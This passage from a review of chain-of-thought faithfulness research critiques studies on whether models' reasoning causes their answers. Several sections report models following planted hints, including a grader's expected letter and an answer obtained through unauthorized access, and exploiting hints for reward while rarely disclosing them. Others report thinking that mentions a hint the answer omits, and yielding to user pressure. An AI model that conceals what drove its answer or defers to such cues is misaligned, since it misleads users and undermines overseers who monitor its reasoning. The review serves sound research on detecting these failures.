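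In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on synthetic school math problems, each paired with the reasoning for a different problem. The model never wrote a valid chain, but it answered 82% of new problems correctly. It solved nearly all problems of up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen, compared with 99% for a model trained on correct chains. A model trained without any chains scored 88% overall and 25% at fifteen operations. The mismatched chains evidently contributed nothing, and the model answered directly from the problem, which works only while the whole calculation fits inside the network.

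Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged training may make chains less faithful, but *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. Its 12-layer models learned to compare and sort the attributes of made-up entities. Early in training, the models often gave right answers after wrong chains, but with longer training the chains and answers came to agree. The training chains were all correct, so later training did not reward the models for abandoning them. The warning should therefore apply to long training on noisy chains, not to all long training. Chains and answers can also agree even when a model doesn't use its chain, so the result leaves open whether the finished models used theirs.

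### How far this carries over to large models

The thresholds in these experiments come from one small model and one task. Wang and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the next section covers. Zhong has since proposed in *emergent reasoning* (2026) that training on chains with little noise may turn pattern-matching models into causal reasoners, but says he has not tested this beyond the synthetic task.

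The limit on skipping does appear in larger models. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models tracked four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and wrote down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, carried the change through to their answer 16–18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97–100% of the time. The increase is partly because weak models can't track swaps, whatever the starting arrangement. But even when their own steps had been correct up to the replacement, the smallest models followed the change only 39–44% of the time.

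None of the models could do the task internally. Without written steps, they scored close to chance on problems with four or more swaps. With two swaps, the larger post-trained Qwen3 model got 58% right without a chain, so it was beginning to solve those problems directly. Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models often depended less on their chains. Xin argues that the two results are compatible, because a chain can be redundant when a model can do the task internally, but not when the task needs more steps than it can do that way. A larger model can skip the written steps on more problems, but it also follows them more reliably on problems where it needs them.

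Some evidence of a second route also comes from a commercial model. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a lookup of approximate sums with features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying. It gave this explanation after answering, so the example doesn't test whether a chain of thought caused an answer, but it does show that such a model can use a route that doesn't appear in its text.

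The noise is the weakest part of the comparison with large models. Wang and colleagues corrupted the step but kept the correct solution, so a wrong step never led to a wrong answer in their data. When a person makes a mistake in a step, it usually carries over into the answer, and such text would teach a model to follow its chain of thought. The synthetic noise is closer to a misprint in a worked solution, or to an explanation written to fit an answer already chosen. Whether a large model learns to skip its reasoning should therefore depend less on how many errors its training text contains than on how often the answers in that text fail to follow from the steps before them.

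## Models trained to reason, compared with models that were not

The small transformer in the previous section learned from next-token prediction, whereas RLVR rewards a correct final answer. RLVR could make answers depend more on the chain, because the steps are more useful on hard problems, or it could leave the chain unused, because the reward doesn't depend on it. In *Correlation or Causation* (September 2025), Fu, Bao and colleagues repeated the six-task experiment on ten models. They concluded that RLVR brings models closer to type I (chain only) and that distillation, which trains a model on another model's reasoning, does not.

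### Hidden thinking and the relative effect

A model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes long exploratory thinking (T), then a tidier visible solution (X) and its answer (Y). Fu and colleagues corrupted T or X, or put a wrong answer in the instruction, while holding everything else fixed. They counted the chain as affecting the answer if either T or X did. They did not use the earlier study's golden chains or reworded instructions, and they treated any rise in accuracy as zero.

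To compare models with different starting accuracies, they divided each effect by its largest possible size:

relative effect = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The relative effect is the drop in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy, which is the largest drop possible. A model that drops from 90% to zero and one that drops from 70% to zero both have a relative effect of 100%. On multiplication, corrupting R1's visible solution lowered its accuracy from 0.990 to 0.652, a relative effect of 0.338/0.990, or 34.1%. Corrupting its thinking lowered accuracy only to 0.988, a relative effect of 0.2%.

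| Task | No intervention | Corrupted visible solution | Corrupted thinking | Planted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.6% | 27.8% | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| Multiplication | 99.0% | 65.2% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 85.8% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| ProofWriter | 89.3% | 79.3% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| FOLIO | 79.9% | 63.7% | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| LogiQA | 80.7% | 74.0% | 80.6% | 81.2% |

MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, replaces GSM8K in this comparison. The visible solution had a significant effect on every task, but the thinking had no significant effect on any. The planted answer had a significant effect only on Addition, where R1 answered 9 fewer of 500 questions correctly. Addition is therefore type III, and the other five tasks are type I.

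The relative effect makes the logic tasks look less sensitive than they are, because a model can score well above zero by guessing. R1's drop on FOLIO is 20% of its starting accuracy but 35% of the gap between its starting accuracy and the accuracy expected from guessing.

### What R1 may be copying

Fu and colleagues corrupted R1's thinking but left its visible solution in place. If that solution already stated the product, R1 only had to copy it, even if the thinking had helped produce it. The 0.2% is therefore only the direct effect of the thinking. To include its effect through the visible solution, they needed to corrupt the thinking and let R1 write a new solution.

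When the visible solution was corrupted instead, R1's intact thinking still contained its working, and probably its answer. That may be why R1 still got 65% of the products right, while GPT-4, which has no separate thinking, fell from 85.8% to 4.0%. R1 may also have multiplied the numbers again. Because R1 can use either text when the other is corrupted, changing one at a time may understate how much it depends on the two together. Corrupting both at once would test this.

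The thinking of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the other large model trained with RLVR, had a detectable direct effect on four of the six tasks. R1's thinking had no such effect on any task according to the results table, although the paper's text gives a figure of 33%.

### The share of type I tasks

| Models | Type I tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and 70B | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3 of 6 (50%) |
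| Three models distilled from R1 | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| QwQ-32B | 5 of 6 (83%) |

The five ordinary models average 30%, and the five reasoning-trained models average 63%. Fu and colleagues also report that the chain had no detectable effect on the answer (types II and IV) in 47% of the ordinary models' tasks and about 6% of the reasoning-trained models' tasks.

Much of this gap may come from the age of the ordinary models. All the tasks behind the 47% come from the four models from 2023. In the newer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not specially trained to reason, the chain affected the answer on all six tasks, and the share of type I tasks was the same as in the distilled models.

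The fairest comparison is between three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The instruction-tuned and distilled versions each have three type I tasks, and QwQ has five. Across all the reasoning-trained models, RLVR produced type I in 10 of 12 cases and distillation alone in 9 of 18. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.12 for that difference, even if we treat results from the same model as independent. R1 also doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because DeepSeek combined it with fine-tuning on written solutions.

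Type I also doesn't mean the chain has a large effect. The relative effect of R1's visible solution averages 26% across the six tasks, while the chain's effect in GPT-3.5 averages 40%. R1 differs more from GPT-3.5 in how little the planted answer swayed it, with an average effect of 0.7% compared with 16%. The comparison is rough because the two models did not solve exactly the same tasks.

### Why GPT-4 changed type on GSM8K

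Bao and colleagues classed GPT-4 on GSM8K as type I, but Fu and colleagues class it as type IV, meaning that the answer depends on neither the chain nor the instruction. Both papers report the same accuracies. The type I label rested only on the gain from golden chains. Fu and colleagues left out that test, which leaves only a small, non-significant drop in accuracy when the chain is corrupted.

Fu and colleagues interpret type IV as memorized answers. That can't be right for GPT-4 on GSM8K, where the model got only half the questions right without a chain of thought.

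The new rules also moved GPT-4 on ProofWriter from type III to type I, again because they excluded a result obtained with golden chains. In all, the rules changed the type of 7 of the 24 original pairings, although the models were the same. The number of type I pairings rose from 4 to 6, and the number of type III pairings fell from 10 to 4. Llama 2 70B went from no type I tasks to two. Fu and colleagues applied the same rules to the newer models, so their comparison is consistent, but a difference of two type I tasks is no larger than the change the rules alone produced in Llama.

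### Following a model through RLVR

Measuring one model before and after training avoids the problem of comparing models of different ages. Fu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B on math problems, one starting from the base model and the other from the instruction-tuned model. They used GRPO, an RLVR algorithm that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. The effects below are averages of their relative effects on the six tasks.

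| Starting model | Training steps | Type I tasks | Effect of the chain | Direct effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 41% | 56% |
| Base | 600 | 1 | 68% | 15% |
| Base | 1,000 | 0 | 63% | 11% |
| Base | 2,000 | 2 | 65% | 15% |
| Instruction-tuned | 0 | 1 | 61% | 7% |
| Instruction-tuned | 200 | 2 | 53% | 8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 1,000 | 3 | 63% | 13% |
| Instruction-tuned | 2,000 | 4 | 59% | 5% |

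In the instruction-tuned model, the number of type I tasks rose steadily from one to four, and average accuracy rose from 59% to 62%. But the chain's average effect fell slightly, with drops from 90% to 73% on MATH-500, from 50% to 39% on ProofWriter and from 58% to 46% on FOLIO. Three tasks became type I because the planted answer no longer had a detectable effect. On LogiQA, a fall in its relative effect from 3.1% to 1.9% was enough for this.

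Although the model had trained only on math problems, its resistance to a planted answer carried over to the three logic tasks, but not to arithmetic. On Addition, the planted answer's effect rose from 7% to 20%.

The base model's results better support the claim that RLVR strengthens the chain's role. The chain's average effect rose from 41% to 68%, but all of that gain came in the first 600 steps. Base models follow instructions poorly, so part of the gain may have come from learning to write a chain and an answer in the expected format. The number of type I tasks doesn't reliably indicate the size of the effects. After 1,000 steps, the base model had no type I tasks, even though its average instruction effect was at its smallest.

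On this evidence, RLVR made models harder to sway with a planted answer. It strengthened the chain of thought's effect on the answer only in the model where that effect was weak before training.

### Irrelevant facts in math problems

Fu and colleagues explain these changes by saying that RLVR teaches models to ignore features that merely happen to correlate with the answer. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini add one or two irrelevant numerical facts to each MATH-500 problem. One problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The altered version also states that a = 7 and b = −5. They then calculated the share of accuracy that each model lost:

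Δ = (accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the altered problems) / accuracy on the originals

The instruction-tuned model became substantially more robust over the 2,000 steps, with Δ falling from 39% to about 17%. Across both training runs, the correlation between changes in Δ and changes in the number of type I tasks was −0.68 (p = 0.065). That p-value corresponds to eight data points, so the calculation seems to include the two starting models, whose changes are zero by definition.

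The link between this test and the causal types is also weaker than Fu and colleagues suggest. A model might use the irrelevant 7 in its chain and then follow the chain to a wrong answer. It would fail the test but still be type I, because the irrelevant fact affected the answer through the chain.

The test does show a difference between training methods that accuracy alone does not. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same set of problems with each method, distillation scored higher on the original MATH-500 and RLVR scored higher on the altered version. Applying RLVR to a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model raised both scores and narrowed the gap between them.

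Fu and colleagues' other comparison is more favorable to distillation. At 32 billion parameters, the instruction's average direct effect was 2.5% in the distilled model and 5.3% in the instruction-tuned one. They call this change minimal, although it is larger than the drop from 7.5% to 5.5% that they report for RLVR.

### Fine-tuning and preference tuning

Before RLVR became common, developers usually turned a base model into an assistant in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses, and preference tuning then trains it to favor responses that people or other models ranked higher. Bao and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model: the base model, a fine-tuned version and one tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Each version received the same four demonstrations. The effects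 are average absolute changes in accuracy over the six tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | Effect of the chain | Direct effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.3% | 20.4 points | 11.1 points |
| Fine-tuned | 30.0% | 17.9 points | 15.6 points |
| Preference-tuned | 27.5% | 13.8 points | 6.6 points |

Fine-tuning strengthened the instruction's direct effect on the answer and slightly weakened the effect of the chain of thought. After preference tuning, both effects were weaker than in the base model, which makes answers less sensitive to irrelevant wording but also less sensitive to the reasoning.

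Fu and colleagues later converted these results into relative effects, which are less reliable here. On Addition, the base model got only 1 of 500 sums right, and losing that one counts as a relative effect of 100%. With Addition included, the instruction's average effect falls by nearly half, from 36.9% in the base model to 19.7% after preference tuning. Without it, the averages for the three versions are 24%, 27% and 24%, so the reduction from preference tuning disappears. The effects in points are more robust. They are still about 13, 19 and 9 points when both arithmetic tasks are left out.

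### Conflicting results from other tests

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 mostly newer models by deleting one sentence at a time from the chain of thought. On GSM8K, OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 87.5% of deletions, and two R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters did so after 91–93%. The rates were 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks causes the difference.

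Their evidence for that explanation is weak. R1 models of those two sizes are distilled, so they learned from R1's text rather than from reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty also classed Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training partly because of how it behaved, then used its behavior as evidence for their explanation.

Empty or unreadable responses may also have produced much of o4-mini's apparent dependence on its steps. When it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, a single sentence of its chain led it back to its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would match that answer about half the time.

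By contrast, *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts counterfactual reasoning into a model's output, found that within families of related models, supervised fine-tuning tended to preserve faithfulness, while adding RLVR could reduce it. Basu and Chakraborty put that loss at 10–14 points. RFEval counts a model as faithful only if its position stays consistent from its reasoning to its answer and the reasoning influences the answer. Most failures came from inconsistent positions after flawed reasoning. A model that ignored an inserted flaw without saying so and answered correctly would presumably count as inconsistent, so RLVR might lower this score partly by making models better at rejecting bad reasoning.

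### Rewarding the link itself

Several groups have tried to train a stronger link from chain to answer. The most direct way is to add a bonus to the RLVR reward when changing the chain makes the answer less likely. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, shuffle the lines of the chain, so that each line keeps its content but loses its place. The score is

F = ℓ(original chain) − average ℓ(shuffled chains)

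where ℓ is the average log probability per token of the model's original answer. If ℓ is −0.1 after the original chain and averages −0.7 after the shuffled ones, F is 0.6. Only correct responses qualify for the bonus, which depends on how their F scores rank among the other correct responses to the same question.

Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on one logic task and one number puzzle, then tested it on 500 problems from five new tasks:

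| Training | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 41.8% |
| Bonus based on cutting the chain short (two versions) | 34.2% |
| Bonus based on inserting mistakes | 43.0% |
| Bonus if another model can get the answer from the chain | 43.8% |
| Bonus based on shuffling | 46.8% |

The 5-point gain over ordinary RLVR is a difference of 25 problems. On new problems from the training tasks, both methods scored 34.5% at the default difficulty. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative.

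The bonuses based on cutting the chain short left the model less accurate than it was before training. Yu and colleagues found that existing bonuses of this kind can encourage less informative chains and discourage exploration and self-correction. A frozen copy of the original model calculates their own score, F, so the bonus rewards text whose order matters to that copy, whether or not the model in training uses it. A chain that ends by stating the answer may also score well, because shuffling moves that line away from the end.

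Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the reward unchanged but change how the model learns from it. In one version, the model writes its response normally, but its answer tokens can't attend to the prompt during the update, so the update can't reinforce a direct route from prompt to answer. In tests on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, shortcuts were more visible in the chains of thought, and in some settings the models were also less susceptible to wrong hints.

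While checking their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled 14-billion-parameter R1 model in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the chain changed Qwen's answer probabilities less than the R1 model's. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is unreliable. It may also be that a chain can disclose more while affecting the answer less. If so, training a model to disclose what influenced its answer would not guarantee that the answer depends on the chain, or vice versa.

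Basu and Chakraborty reward a model when deleting a step changes its answer. They report an average reward of −0.13, compared with −0.34 for ordinary RLVR, after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 examples. The two methods optimize different rewards, so these averages don't show that the model came to rely more on its steps.

Rewarding consistent chains can also backfire. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that the faithfulness of models that handle both images and text generally declined during reinforcement learning. When only correct answers supported by a consistent chain earned credit, the models learned to follow captions or reasoning already in the prompt.

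Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to disclose what influenced their answers, rather than targeting the causal link between chain and answer. They reward a chain when another model can use it to predict how the first model would answer a changed question. In gpt-oss-120b, this added 35 points to a score for detecting when a cue in the prompt had influenced the answer. The score balances catching influenced answers against false alarms. For more general changes to the question, predictions improved by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. A model trained this way may defer to a cue as often as before, since the reward only requires its chain to reveal that it did.

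## Prompts that hint at an answer

Hase and Potts train models to disclose cues that come from an older kind of test. In that test, an experimenter puts a hint at a wrong answer in the prompt, sees whether the model adopts that answer, and checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. The model writes a new chain after reading the hint, so the hint can also influence the answer through the chain. Bao and colleagues instead kept the old chain in place when they planted wrong answers.

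### Two ways to plant an answer

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and biased the prompts in two ways. In some, they reordered the options in the demonstrations so that the correct one was always "(A)". In others, the user suggested an answer, such as "I think the answer is A", and asked for the model's view. When the bias pointed to a wrong option, accuracy fell by as much as 36 points.

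The models rarely mentioned either bias. In one example, a model had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. With ordinary demonstrations, it wrote that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, so the sentence is plausible. When the answer to every demonstration was (A), and (A) was "implausible" in the new question, it wrote that "the eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football or golf, and chose (A). A reader of that chain would think the model was confused about soccer.

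### Hints in reasoning-trained models

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested six types of hint on reasoning-trained models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models were not omitting it for brevity. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the disclosure rate slightly at first, but the gains then leveled off. When a model learned in training to exploit a hint for reward, the share of its chains that mentioned the hint was usually below 2%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models.

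Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. For any given question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched from another answer to the hinted one. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought gave the hint as a reason for the answer.

| Hint | Content | Answers changed | Chains that acknowledged the hint |
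|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

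The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to position (A). It changed 186 answers, but Young excluded it from these rates because it adds no text for a judge to look for.

Across the five hints in the table, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it influenced their answers, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained only about 7% of the variation between models. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. Young concludes that training matters more than size, which is plausible, but the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. Rates could also vary widely between hints for the same model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint in 96.4% of cases and the professor hint in 24.2%.

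The disclosure rate for the consistency hint may be too low. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs, and the answer changed in only 11% of the runs with the consistency hint. A model sometimes switches answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, and a faithful chain of thought would then not mention it. If that happened in 3% of runs, about as often as answers changed after the reordering, it would account for nearly 190 of the 650 changed answers. The disclosure rate among the rest could then be as high as 50%.

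DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young used more explicit hints. The unethical hint, for example, told the model to use the leaked information, which makes the hint hard to leave out of the written reasoning. The model version and the judging criteria may also have differed. Whether a hint is helpful also seems to matter. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

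### What the thinking includes and the answer omits

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 responses from the same experiment, all of which gave the hinted answer, and searched the thinking and the answer text separately for keywords related to the hint.

| | Keyword in the answer text | No keyword in the answer text |
|---|---|---|
| **Keyword in the thinking** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
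| **No keyword in the thinking** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A person who read only the answers would see no sign of the hint in about two thirds of cases. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a keyword appeared in 93.0% of the thinking traces but in none of the 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B repeated most of its references in the answer, and only 19.6% of its responses had a keyword in the thinking alone.

Searching for keywords probably overestimates how often the thinking acknowledges a hint, because ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation" can easily occur in thousands of tokens about a science question. For the consistency hint, 72.2% of responses had a keyword in the thinking alone, but Claude Sonnet 4 had judged that only 35.5% of the chains acknowledged the hint. Short answers also leave out most of the thinking, so they don't necessarily omit the hint selectively.

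Length alone does not explain the differences between hints. Models mentioned the professor in both the thinking and the answer in 58.8% of cases, while keywords for the unethical hint appeared in the thinking but not the answer in 62.7%. Models seem more likely to tell a user that they agree with an expert than that they used a stolen answer key. Young suggests that this is a side effect of rewarding models only for correct answers rather than deliberate deception, but tested neither explanation.

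### Unfaithful but not idle

A chain of thought that omits a hint can still affect the answer, though it is easy to assume otherwise. In the Rooney example, the demonstrations may have led the model to write about American football, and that false premise may then have led it to answer "implausible". The chain would then be unfaithful but still have affected the answer, like the one that copied the triangle's wrong perimeter from the prompt.

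To find out, an experimenter would combine each prompt with each chain and measure the probability of "implausible". Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Chain about the 18-yard box | Chain about American football |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 5% | 85% |
| Every demonstration has answer (A) | 10% | 90% |

The biased demonstrations directly raise the probability by only 5 points when the soccer chain is held fixed. Their effect through the chain is 80 points, which is how much the football chain raises the probability when the ordinary demonstrations are held fixed. Correcting the mistake about soccer would therefore restore the right answer almost every time.

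If the 85% and the 10% were swapped, the biased demonstrations would raise the probability by 80 points even with the same chain, and the football chain would add only 5. The chain would then have little effect on the answer, and correcting it would hardly help. The model could write the same words in both cases, and a test that only checks for a mention of the hint would give both the same score.

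Zaman and Srivastava made this comparison for chains that did not mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chains clearly affected the answer in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint's direct effect was larger in some cases, such as Gemma-3-4B on two of the sets, while its effect through the chain was larger in others, such as Llama-3-8B on two. Part of the chains' effect came from making the other options less likely.

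How a hint affected the answer also depended on its type. An answer key in the metadata mostly influenced the answer directly. Black squares next to the correct options in the demonstrations, and next to the suggested option in the question, mostly influenced it through the chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava reason that a model can take an answer straight from the metadata and then justify it, while a subtler hint shapes the reasoning itself. In Qwen3-32B, the chains written after a metadata hint even made the hinted answer less likely.

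These chains evidently affected the answers, but the measurement doesn't show which part of them mattered. Some chains may have stated the hinted answer, and Garcia's experiments show that a model can copy an answer from its chain without using the steps before it.

### Giving a model its own reasoning back

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested the same distinction in models that reason about images. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a user's false claim in one of five forms. The bare statement "The answer is" followed by a wrong answer changed the most answers, 57.9% on average across five models. A claim of expertise changed 45.1%, and a claim to be "absolutely convinced" changed 24.0%.

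A panel of language models judged whether the false claim had also distorted the reasoning. The reasoning and the answer nearly always shifted together. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went along with the user in 43.5% of its chains of thought and 40.1% of its answers. Three of the researchers labeled 200 responses and agreed with the panel about as often as with one another.

To test whether the distorted reasoning caused the wrong answers, Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had given in to all five forms of pressure. They replaced its chain with the correct chain it had written without pressure, left the user's claim in the prompt, and asked for only the answer. This is like combining the biased demonstrations with the soccer chain in the Rooney example.

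| Model | MathVision: correct answers restored | PathVQA: correct answers restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 50.0% of 50 | 22.0% of 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.6% of 45 | 0% of 5 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 93.9% of 49 | 44.7% of 47 |
| All three | 79.2% of 144 | 31.4% of 102 |

On MathVision, which contains competition math problems with figures, the false claim affected answers mainly through the chain. PathVQA contains yes-or-no questions about pathology images. Blind guessing would get half of them right, so a rate of 31.4% means the user's claim had a strong direct effect even when the chain was correct. Islam and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much working each task requires.

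The original chains may contain the correct answer, so the models could have recovered some answers by copying. Copying would not easily explain the difference between the tasks, since a pathology chain can contain its answer too. A more serious problem is that no control gave the model its distorted chain back and had it answer again. That procedure alone raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on addition. A similar rise could not explain most of the recovery on MathVision, but it could affect the exact rates.

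Islam and colleagues did not limit their experiment to chains that omitted the user's claim, and some chains openly mentioned it. Their experiment therefore shows that a chain shaped by a hint can cause the answer, whether or not the chain is faithful.

### Hints that need no reasoning

A model can use the hint "the answer is C" by copying one letter. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that tests with such hints are therefore weak evidence about tasks a model can do only by writing out its steps. METR made the hints complicated enough that models had to reason to use them, and the chains of thought then nearly always showed that reasoning. Young makes a related point using the keyword results, which show that a model's thinking often contains information about a hint that its answer omits.

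METR's argument is strong when the thing to detect is a long computation. If exploiting a hint required a computation like the longer swap problems in Xin's experiment, the model would have to write it out somewhere.

However, a simple hint can also affect a task that needs reasoning. The model may need several steps to argue that a sentence about Rooney is implausible, but none to pick "(A)" as the answer to argue for. The chain would then contain the argument without the hint that led the model to make it. Users' opinions and patterns in the examples are hints of this kind, and both are common outside experiments. METR's reply therefore supports reading chains to catch complicated plans more than to catch bias.

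### Whether omitting a hint makes a chain unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to measuring faithfulness by whether a chain mentions the hint. In their tests on small models, at least 80% of the chains behind hinted answers did not mention it. Replacing those chains with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. They count the chains whose replacement changed the answer as faithful by this second test.

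The result shows that the chains affected the answers. However, the chain about American football would also pass the ellipsis test if it caused the answer, and it would still mislead a reader. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition that rules out such chains, but they still want people to use chains for communication and monitoring, provided that they verify them by other means. The two groups therefore disagree more about the definition than about how far to trust an unverified chain.

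If many omissions are accidents of compression, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, a model might mention the hint if it explained itself again. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept the *n* that gave the hinted answer. If *c* of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 with 16 chains. For the metadata and black squares, it hardly rose in the small models.

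Such a rise can occur even if few chains disclose the hint. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the probability that at least one of 16 did so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Users normally read only one chain, which would not mention the professor 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if disclosure were random, the curves for all the hints should rise similarly. But a hint that a model mentions once in a thousand chains would give a nearly flat curve even if disclosure were random. The measure shows that Gemma can sometimes report the professor's influence, but it doesn't show that the chains omitting it were merely incomplete.

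Their automatic judge was also weak. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. But it marked about 100 chains for every 116 that mentioned the hint, so the overall disclosure rate may be roughly right even though many individual labels are wrong. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusion from the ellipsis test stayed the same when they repeated it on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

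### How the rate depends on the classifier

The same responses can yield different disclosure rates depending on who or what reads them. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared classifiers on the 10,276 changed answers from *Lie to Me*. One was a pipeline that searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and sent chains without a match to three language models for a majority vote. Another was Claude Sonnet 4, which produced the rates given earlier.

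| Responses | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Sycophancy hint | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency hint | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata hint | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Young also gives a rate of 74.4% for the text patterns alone, but the separate rates for the five hints imply about 82%, so it is unclear how much the three language models added.

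The choice of classifier also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the pipeline and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third. These results contradict Young's earlier claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings were stable across the two classifiers.

For the sycophancy hint, the pipeline and Claude disagreed mostly about chains in which the model mentions the professor and then claims to have reached the same answer independently. The pipeline accepted 883 chains that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only 2 that the pipeline rejected. For metadata hints, Claude was often more lenient than the pipeline. It could treat a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgment even though no text pattern matched. There are no human labels to settle which classifier was right.

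Young describes this as a difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. But Claude, like the pipeline, sees only the text, which can't establish whether the answer depended on the hint. The evidence for that is the model's switch from its earlier answer. Claude can judge whether the chain gives the hint as a reason for the answer. A chain that mentions the professor but presents the analysis as independent at least makes the reader aware of the suggestion, though it may also falsely reassure them that the model checked it. Counting such chains separately would be more informative than putting them in either category.

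## Demonstrations with wrong, noisy or reworded content

Demonstrations whose answer is always "(A)" can lead a model to choose option (A), even though the pattern is irrelevant to the problems. A model can imitate a demonstration's method, its solution format, and surface patterns such as recurring words or answers. Researchers test which of these a model uses by corrupting one and keeping the others intact.

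### Invalid steps to the right answer

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in all eight of their math demonstrations so that it no longer led to the answer, but kept the questions and the correct answers. One question was how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35.

| | Valid demonstration | Invalid demonstration |
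|---|---|---|
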